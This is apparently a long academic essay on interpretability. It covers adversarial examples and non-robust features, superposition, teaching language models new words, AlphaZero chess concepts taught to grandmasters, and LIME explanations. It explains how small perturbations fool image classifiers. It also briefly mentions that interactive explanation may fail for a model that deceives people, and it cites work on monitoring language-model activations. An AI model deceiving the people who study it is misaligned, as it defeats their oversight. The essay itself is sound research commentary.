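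The example also makes it hard to say what an artefact is. The colours that a bird sees depend on its receptors as well as on the feathers, so they too arise when an instrument interacts with the world. We could add that an artefact must be unwanted, but then the same pattern would be an artefact for one purpose and not for another, like the overshoot in the heart signal. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), an earlier version of the article, Buckner gives the example of lens flares. Photographers usually treat them as defects, but the director J. J. Abrams put them in his first *Star Trek* film on purpose. (One fan counted 721.)

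Buckner admits that the concept is "surprisingly difficult to define", and he doesn't settle on a definition. This is a smaller problem than it might seem, because knowing what causes the overshoot allows someone to use it safely, and the cause is the same even when a different purpose makes the overshoot unwelcome.

### Sorting the features

Buckner proposes sorting features by asking three questions in turn:

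- Does the feature predict reliably on new data?
- If so, can people make sense of it?
- If not, is it an inherent pattern in the data or an artefact?

Standard tests in machine learning answer the first question. On the second, Buckner is too quick to equate the features that people can understand with the robust ones, because a feature can be brittle and easy to understand, as the example of an odd number of bright dots showed. In *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour* (2021), Buckner suggests that people can often guess a network's label for a nonsense image because the image resembles the thing on the label, as an inkblot can look like a duck without anyone taking it for one. The networks had to choose a label from a fixed list, so they could not reject the image as meaningless.

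The third question is the hardest. Buckner suggests starting with a taxonomy of non-robust features and finding out which network designs and settings produce each type. He takes his first two types from Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Goh looked at weighted sums of pixel values for telling trucks from frogs. Among the sums he started with, those that were easy to reverse were also poor predictors, so he had to build useful non-robust features, which he did in two ways.

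An *ensemble* combines many weak clues. Suppose there are 100 clues, each with a usefulness of only 0.1 on the scale that Ilyas and colleagues use, and their errors are independent. When we add them up, the errors largely cancel, and the total has a usefulness of about 0.71. But if a permitted alteration can shift every clue by 0.2, the worst-case average for the total is about −0.71, so the ensemble is useful and non-robust. (Buckner's article describes ensembles as robust, which is a mistake.)

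A *containment* mixes a good feature with a worthless one. The ear feature from the earlier example has a usefulness of 0.8, and alterations can shift it by only 0.1. If we add an equal amount of meaningless static that alterations can shift by 3, then rescale, the mixture has a usefulness of 0.57 and a worst-case average of −1.63. It therefore also counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its usefulness comes from the ears.

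Buckner compares containments to "grue", because both seem to be artificial combinations. He would treat containments as artefacts, since a better feature can always replace them, but science might want to keep ensembles. This seems right, because the clues in an ensemble really are in the images, even if each is too weak to be worth noticing.

Engstrom and colleagues replied to Goh that containments can't explain the most striking result of Ilyas and colleagues, which came from the experiment where each image had the next class's label. A small alteration to a containment would have changed only the static and left the original animal's ears. A network trained on these images would have learned to link those ears with the wrong label and failed on ordinary photographs, but it got many of them right. Goh agreed that the experiments distinguish between the two types, but said that nobody yet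 had a concise definition that distinguishes them.

### Checking with other methods

Buckner's second strategy, triangulation, comes from sociology. No survey method is perfectly reliable, so sociologists ask people the same question in several ways and trust an answer more if it keeps coming up. Similarly, a feature that many different machine learning methods find in the same data is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

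Li and colleagues in effect carried out this test in 2023. They made one set of images that contained only robust features and another that contained only non-robust ones, according to networks trained to predict labels. They then trained new networks on each set by four methods: predicting labels, recognising altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden parts of a picture, and removing added noise. Finally, they trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary images. A score of 1 would mean that nothing was lost. Here are the lowest of the four scores:

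| Dataset | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

The low scores for non-robust features came from the methods that don't use labels. Non-robust features from networks trained without labels didn't transfer to other methods either.

Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred well between three different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. An image that fools several networks of different designs is therefore weaker evidence against an artefact if all of them learned from labels, because they may share an artefact of that method. Buckner had warned that researchers who don't know which choices produce which features won't know what to vary.

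These results favour the artefact hypothesis, but they can't prove it. Agreement between very different methods is good evidence that a pattern is real, but disagreement is much weaker evidence that it isn't. For example, birds see real colours in feathers that humans can't see.

The robust features also failed some tests. Li and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images with only robust features, then used a stronger attack than Ilyas and colleagues had. The networks that learned from labels got only 3.52% of the attacked images right, and those that learned by recognising altered copies of images got 0.23%. How easily a network can be fooled therefore depends on how it learns as well as on the features in its training images.

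### Other reasons to trust a feature

Buckner's last strategy applies when nobody can make a feature intelligible. Philosophers of science judge explanations by how easily people grasp them, but also by their precision, factual accuracy, fit with established theory, and whether they still hold when background conditions change. A feature that did well by the other standards might be worth using even if nobody understood it. The tests with blur and noise showed that the non-robust features in medical images do badly by the last standard.

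The earlier version of the article proposed a different test, changing the feature to see whether anything else changes. Buckner describes cycling through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else while he lived in Germany, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day. But taking medicine to prevent the aura would not have changed the forest. In protein folding, by contrast, scientists might be able to show that a pattern is real by using it to produce a particular fold.

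The test is less helpful for photographs, because changing either the fine detail or the ears in a picture of a cat does nothing to the cat. Buckner thought that requiring every real feature to pass might be too strict, and the published article leaves the test out.

### An artefact with a known cause

The most developed candidate explanation for where artefacts come from is superposition, the overlap that results when a network packs many features into few dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became easier to fool as they packed in more features, though the researchers hesitated to say how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis, who think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, counted the active dictionary items in an image classifier. In its last stage, ordinary photographs activated about 126 items on average, while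 images altered by a strong, repeated attack activated about 351. We would expect this increase if an attack works by nudging many overlapping features at once.

A small example shows how overlap creates a pattern that is in neither the picture nor the network alone. Suppose a network has to store the evidence for three things (truck, car and ship) in two numbers:

- p = truck − 0.6 × ship
- q = car + 0.8 × ship

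It uses p as its score for truck, q for car, and 0.8q − 0.6p for ship. This works well when only one kind of evidence is present. Now take a picture of a truck and change each kind of evidence by 0.2:

| | Truck | Car | Ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence in the original | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Network's scores | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Evidence after the change | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Network's scores | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.28 |

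The evidence still favours the truck, but the network outputs "car", partly because slight evidence of a ship raises the score for car and lowers the score for truck. With three numbers instead of two, the network could have kept the evidence separate and produced the correct output.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using a task of the same kind where they knew exactly how much evidence each input contained. They calculated the best attack in advance from the overlaps, and a standard search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed.

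They also explained why one attack can fool several networks. If some kinds of evidence often occur together in the data, training arranges their features to interfere as little as possible. Strong correlations leave few ways to do this, so separately trained networks end up with similar overlaps. Attacks transferred to another network 5% of the time when the data had no such correlations, and 98% when the correlations fixed the arrangement almost completely. This closely fits Buckner's description of an artefact. The data determine which features overlap, but they overlap only because the network has to compress them. Attacks can therefore transfer between networks without containing any real sign of the new class.

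The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and squeezed the activity through a narrow layer just before the output. With two units in that layer, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other eight classes with a correlation of 0.89, but the network got only 59% of ordinary images right. With ten units, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. The theory therefore worked best on a network too inaccurate to be useful, although overlaps in earlier layers, which they didn't measure in this test, could still matter. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only cause. Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which fooled one network but from which others learned nothing, seem to be closer to noise.

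If a feature is an artefact, people may be able to understand it without learning to perceive it. An account of how the patches overlap is enough to understand the checkerboards, and it requires no new concept. Similarly, a person who knows how features overlap in a network can explain why a trace of ship turned a truck into a car. The artefact hypothesis therefore somewhat supports explanatory optimism, because a pattern that looks alien may be a side effect of familiar features.

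In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), a classifier that could use only non-robust features scored well above chance on test images in which only robust features were useful. This suggests that the two kinds of feature reflect some of the same underlying patterns, which could help explain how networks learn from images with the wrong labels.

Superposition and real non-robust features can also exist together. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units and reproduce them. He made 70 of the features 30 times weaker than the other 30, as a stand-in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly those 70 at all four settings he tried, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of them. The weak features were real, because Elimadi had put them in the data, and dropping them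 left fewer features to pack into the same 20 units. But the task had no labels, and leaving out such weak features adds very little to the error, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers.

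## The view that unfamiliar machine concepts can be named and taught

Some of the features that puzzle people may be useful ways of sorting the world that people have never learned, rather than noise or artefacts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words, or neologisms, for what networks have learned, because people and machines divide up the world differently. One of their examples is the program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts. AlphaGo may have recognised some general pattern on the board, but Hewitt and colleagues think nobody has yet identified it.

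Supporters of this view also think familiar words can mislead. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment. A new name would remind researchers that what the unit responds to probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have yet to find.

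A good new word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys almost nothing. On this view, a full list of a network's calculations is too detailed, and a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up pieces for a better position" is too general. Finally, people must be able to learn the concept. Hewitt and colleagues borrow this condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with guidance but not yet alone.

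### Would a long description do?

Hewitt and colleagues answer several rival views, including the idea that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. The most serious rival view is that machines do have unfamiliar concepts, but ordinary language can describe them. People often learn something new without coining a word for it, because they can describe it with a longer phrase.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They argue that relying on such descriptions is impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

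Naming a concept can make an account of a network much shorter. If a concept takes 40 words to describe and comes up 200 times, describing it each time takes 8,000 words, while defining a term once and then using it takes 240. New words could therefore help with rules that are too long to hold in mind. But if every machine concept can be described in existing words, none of them is alien, and each new word only abbreviates a description that people still have to understand.

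Other critics want a complete map of a network's parts and what each one does. Hewitt and colleagues reply that such maps become unmanageable for large networks, and that biologists still don't understand the nervous system of a tiny worm despite having mapped every connection in it. They add that it is unclear where an exact account with no abstraction would stop, since below the network's units lie the code, the silicon and the atoms. These are fair replies to someone who wants every detail, but they are weaker against mechanistic research in general, because the account of modular addition in terms of dials was itself an abstraction, and the researchers tested it against the network's internal steps.

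Since then, the view that ordinary language is enough has gained some support. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for describing a language model's internal activity in English. One network writes a description, and a second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this method on the language model Qwen3-8B, using material such as English essays by writers of nine different native languages. The researchers asked the model about hidden facts, such as a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activity than from the text.

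But a description can contain enough information to identify a network's activity without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions were enough to pick out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. The system's developer took this mostly as a sign that the encoding worked, not that the descriptions were good. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that another model, Claude, writes summaries of the preceding text, and both networks first learn from these. This partly accounts for the readable English.

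### Teaching a network a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried out new words on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model begins by replacing each word, or piece of a word, with a list of numbers called its embedding. Neologism learning trains one new embedding:

1. Add an invented word to the model's vocabulary and give it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
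2. Take ordinary questions and add a request that uses the new word, as in "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer."
3. Pair each question with an answer that shows the intended concept, such as a single sentence, and with one of the model's usual answers, which doesn't.
4. Adjust the new embedding to make the first answer more likely and the second less likely, while every other weight stays fixed.

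Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves out the new word.

Let c be the change since the start of training in the natural logarithm of the wanted answer's probability, and r the same change for the unwanted answer. Training reduces

−ln σ(β(c − r)) − ln σ(βc), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and β is a fixed number, here 0.2. At the start c and r are both 0, so the total is 1.39. If c rises to 5 and r falls to −5, the total drops to 0.44. The second term prevents a bad solution in which both answers become less likely. If c falls to −5 and r to −15, the gap between them is the same as before, but the total is 1.44, slightly worse than at the start.

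The researchers taught Gemma seven words in this way, each from 700 questions, and tested them on 100 others. For each word, they measured the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers, and how much of that gap the word closed. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2, so a word that brought the average down to about 22 would close half the gap.

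They also asked Gemma what the new words meant, which they call self-verbalisation. Gemma had seen only examples, not definitions. One word had been trained on deliberately wrong answers, and Gemma still described the answers that go with it as incomplete and incoherent, "like a digital shrug". The researchers checked such descriptions with a plug-in test, in which they replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured whether it produced the same behaviour. They tested single-word synonyms from Gemma and longer descriptions that a stronger model wrote from Gemma's answers to a dozen questions.

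| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

(A figure above 100% means that the answers went further than the training examples.)

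The long descriptions did about as well as the new words for most concepts, which favours the view that ordinary language is enough. The main exception, frequent use of "like", is easy to describe in English, so the failure was in Gemma's description of its own word.

### When "lack" means "short"

In an informal early test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for its word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to a single sentence. Gemma ended a lack answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they reliably produce the behaviour even though people see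 no connection in meaning.

The researchers compared "lack" with making no extra request, so some of the effect might come from adding any odd request. But "record", another of Gemma's synonyms for a single-sentence word, closed none of the gap.

Some of the other synonyms seem to reflect the embeddings the words started with in training. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself. Asking for a "precise" answer closed 48% of the gap for short answers, but asking for a "lone" answer closed only 1% of the gap for "like". A model's description of its own concept can therefore partly reflect its starting point in training, which is a good reason to use the plug-in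 test.

Machine-only synonyms are good evidence that familiar words can mislead. Someone who read "lack" in a model's description of its own behaviour would probably misunderstand it. But these synonyms aren't evidence of a concept that people can't grasp, since anyone can learn that "lack" makes these models brief.

All seven concepts in the table were also human ones that the researchers chose in advance. The position paper had started instead from a model's own judgments, training a word on the answers that a Gemma model rated highest. When requests used that word to ask for "extremely" good responses, the answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 by the model's own rating, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. In the researchers' example, the good answer was effusive and the bad one was a refusal. This result reveals something about the model's preferences, but a sentence of ordinary English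 is enough to describe it.

A better candidate for a machine concept is "more probable according to Gemini than a reference answer". People can define this property but can't easily see it in a text. A new word got Gemma to produce such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples. Nobody tested whether a person could learn to recognise these answers.

An independent test favoured plain English over new words for concepts that people can already express. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words for the language model Mistral 7B. The word for short answers cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, and an ordinary instruction cut it to 55. For answers suitable for young children, the ordinary instruction closed 86% of the gap and the new word closed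 69%. When Park and colleagues used both new words in one prompt, the figure for the child-friendly word fell to 23%. This counts against the claim that new words combine as easily as "house" and "boat", although Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations.

### Finding chess concepts that people lack

Networks did the learning in these experiments, but in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves to guide a search through possible continuations.

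The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activity of one of the network's layers. A direction is a list of weights, one for each unit, and a position's score for the concept is the weighted sum of the units' activity. To find a direction v, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with others that it had explored and rejected, and required that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

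where z⁺ₜ is the layer's activity after t moves of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ its activity after t moves of a rejected one. If the plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that met these conditions, they looked for the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of the weights to 0. (The search has to exclude a direction made up entirely of zeros, which meets the conditions trivially.)

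Suppose a layer has three units, with activity (4, 1, 2) in the preferred continuation and (1, 1, 3) in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) qualifies because its score is higher for the preferred continuation (4 against 1), while (0, 0, 1) fails because its score is lower (2 against 3). Many directions pass a single comparison, so the researchers used several rejected continuations that branched off at different moves. They also used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves, which favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

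Many of the resulting directions were probably concepts that people already knew, or flukes that fitted a single position. The researchers therefore first filtered the directions by testing whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the directions.

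The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activity from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and the activity from human games in 7,857. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games, for every number they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 1.8% of the original candidates.

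This tests whether a concept is new to human games, which isn't quite the same as being new to human players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, that people have limited time and energy and often choose safer or more practical moves. So a player might know an idea but rarely risk it.

### Four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each one studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts, so the study tested teaching by example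 and not naming. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

On one concept, a grandmaster's score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of the opponent's king. In one continuation, this let AlphaZero give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

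Another concept involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles on this concept but missed it in one of the later ones. After studying, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

### Thirteen concepts and no control group

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If it measures variation between the 13 concepts, it should be at least 0.32, given the published counts. By a cruder test, if each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about once in 18 tries. This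 is encouraging evidence of learning but far from conclusive, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

A larger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no human control group. They used training on random positions as a control for the student network, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and then took the same test. The players may have learned only that the answer was likely to be a slow, surprising move. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves.

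Selection also limits what the result shows about AlphaZero as a whole. The researchers tested only concepts that formed a single direction and that another network had learned from examples, so the improvement on 8 of 13 isn't an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The discarded candidates don't show that people can't learn the rest, because nobody knows how many were real concepts.

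If the grandmasters did learn, these concepts were unfamiliar but not alien. But it is hard to say exactly what they learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept. A player could recognise such a pattern without being able to state it, much as people recognise faces.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose making the lessons interactive. A language model would work out what a person already knows and choose explanations and exercises to suit. They accept that this may be the wrong method for a model that might deceive people. Even an honest model could teach a simpler idea than the one its own computation uses, so people would still need to be tested, as the grandmasters were, on whether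 they can predict what the model does in new cases.

### Understanding a result without understanding the rule

People can also learn something from a network without learning how it works. A recent case in mathematics shows the difference. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. It held that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed overall. A map meets the first condition exactly when its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than 0.

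In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, who checked it with proof-checking software, report that the announcement credits the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. With u = 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
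- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, u is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0. A reader can check this by hand without understanding why it works. The determinant could have had up to 1,329 nonconstant terms, but they all cancel.

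In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gave an explanation that relies on fewer apparent coincidences. The cubic polynomial (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways, depending on which of the three factors we choose as the linear one. Multiplication can therefore send three different pairs to the same cubic, just as the map sends three points to one. If the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic and we fix the scale of the factors, multiplication is reversible locally but not globally, meaning that we can recover the pair from the product as long as we already know roughly what the pair is.

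The remaining task is to cut this construction down to a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves by calculation that one kind of cut works, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why. Similarly, *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of variables appear in the formula but not the numbers in front of them.

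Mathematicians therefore understood most of this result very quickly. But Tao's explanation shows why the map is a counterexample, not what features or steps led Fable to it. The explanation would be just as good if a person had found the map, or if Fable had found it by luck. So how quickly people understand discoveries made with AI is poor evidence about whether they can understand a network's decision rule.

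The chess study comes closer to AlphaZero's decision rule, because its concepts came from AlphaZero's own activity and the grandmasters had to predict new moves. Schut and colleagues also showed that some directions affect AlphaZero's play, since it solved more puzzles on a known chess theme when they pushed its activity along the direction for that theme. They report no such test for the new concepts, so the grandmasters may have learned a pattern that the puzzles share without learning the one that AlphaZero uses.

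In chess and mathematics, and sometimes in medicine, people can at least check an answer without knowing how it was reached. A biopsy might confirm a network's diagnosis of cancer, but it would not show whether the network had detected the tumour or a mark left by the hospital's scanner.

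## The view that partial understanding is enough

People who use a network rarely need to know everything about it. A doctor may want to know why a program diagnosed flu in one patient, while the engineer who maintains the program wants to know why it sometimes fails. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency: knowing the algorithm, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run. She argues that each kind serves different purposes. People can therefore seek the kind they need even when they can't get the others.

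Creel is replying to philosophers who recommend giving up on transparency. Humphreys wrote in 2004 that when nobody can remove a system's opacity, scientists must "abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" and improve their models by trial and error. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who study climate models, think it is impossible to work out how much each part of some models contributes to their successes and failures, so scientists shouldn't try. Giving up on transparency amounts to treating the system purely as an instrument and trusting it because it has worked before.

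Creel accepts that a system's record matters, but gives two reasons to look inside the system as well. First, on several leading accounts of scientific explanation, explaining something means identifying its parts and how they affect one another, and a list of inputs and outputs doesn't reveal either. Second, scientists often can't check a large computation except by doing more computing, so looking inside is one of the few ways to find faults. A good record is also of little use when nobody can tell the successes from the failures.

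In one of her examples, researchers at Google took an image classifier and repeatedly altered pictures of random noise to raise the classifier's score for "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms lifting them, probably because the training set had few photographs of dumbbells on their own. The researchers could tell that the training set needed more such photographs, even though the pictures didn't reveal which units in the network were responsible or how they worked together.

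### Explaining one prediction at a time

Creel's other main example is LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for explaining single predictions. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs them through the network, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. It looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

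Here f(z) is the network's output for an altered copy z, D is the distance between that copy and the original input, and σ controls how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. Limiting the number of features in g keeps the explanation short. An explanation of a flu diagnosis might list sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

The diagnostic system combined hundreds or thousands of small factors rather than adding up a short list of symptoms like this. Creel still counts LIME as providing partial functional transparency, because it identifies what mattered to this decision in terms a doctor can use. A complete trace of the calculation would be more accurate but useless to the doctor.

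A short explanation can also expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of new messages right. Using LIME, they found that it relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. This was enough to see that the classifier would fail on text from anywhere else, without knowing the rest of its rule.

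A small case shows how such an explanation can be right near one input and wrong elsewhere. Suppose a bank uses a tiny network to score loan applications and refuses any that score below 0. With income and debt in thousands of pounds, the network computes

score = income − 30 − max(0, income + debt − 50)

The last term is a hidden unit that stays inactive until income and debt add up to more than 50. An applicant with an income of 28 and a debt of 5 scores −2, so the bank refuses the loan. The table shows this application and three altered copies, with σ set to 5:

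| Income | Debt | Network's score | Weight in the fit | Score from "income − 30" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 5 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| 31 | 5 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 28 | 9 | −2 | 0.53 | −2 |
| 31 | 30 | −10 | about 10⁻¹¹ | 1 |

The best fit is almost exactly "income − 30", with a weight of 0 for debt. This is right for the applicant, who would get the loan by earning £2,000 more, but wrong for someone with the figures in the last row, whom the bank would refuse because of debt. That row barely affects the fit because it is so far from the original application. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can be important to a model overall without being important near a particular input.

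LIME has another limit that matters more for unfamiliar features. It describes predictions in terms people already have, such as whether a word or an image patch is present, regardless of which features the network uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No set of patches can explain this, because the tint is everywhere. Similarly, if a network recognised cats by faint detail in the fur around their ears, LIME might highlight the ears, and most people would assume that the network used the shape of the ears.

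### Rationalisation or idealisation?

Some critics say that methods like LIME only rationalise a decision, giving plausible reasons for it after the fact that may have nothing to do with how the network reached it. Babic and colleagues (2021) call the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates the objection as an argument with three premises:

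- The explanation is a model that computes a different function from the network.
- It sometimes gives different outputs.
- An explanation that differs from the network in both ways probably doesn't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientific models often differ from their subjects in both ways and still help people understand them. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, it gives a pressure of 0.998 bar. The van der Waals equation, which corrects for both assumptions, gives 0.994 bar. For the same amount of gas at the same temperature in a 0.25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 100 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 62 bar. The ideal gas law is false, and badly wrong for dense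 gases, but students who learn it still come to understand something about gases.

Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and Fleisher describes three benefits that they share with LIME. They make a model simple enough to follow. They show what doesn't matter by giving it an obviously false value, such as zero attraction between molecules. They can also leave out things that *do* matter, so that people can concentrate on one pattern. For example, biologists have used game theory to explain why vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to find any. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which removes the effects of chance and genetics and makes the long-term benefit of sharing easier to see.

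This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an explanation must copy the network's calculations to be worth having, but only if what the explanation leaves out doesn't matter to the person using it. Suppose the loan applicant gets a raise of £3,000 and borrows £25,000 for a car. The explanation gave debt a weight of 0, so the applicant expects the bank to approve the loan, but the new application is the one in the last row of the table. Fleisher argues that LIME's focus on small changes is useful because people are more likely to make small changes than large ones, but this applicant made a large change.

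The second and third benefits also conflict. A zero might mean that debt never matters, or that it matters but LIME left it out to focus on something else, and the applicant can't tell which. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate because they have better equations and measurements to compare it with. LIME can report how well its simple model fits the altered copies, but distant copies count very little towards that score, so the model can score well even if it fits them badly.

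An explanation can also match a model's outputs while being wrong about its reasons. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines software that predicts whether a person will be arrested again from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in data she has used, so a simple explanatory model that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. A defendant who asked whether the software had used their race would then be wrongly told that it had. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the explanation is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

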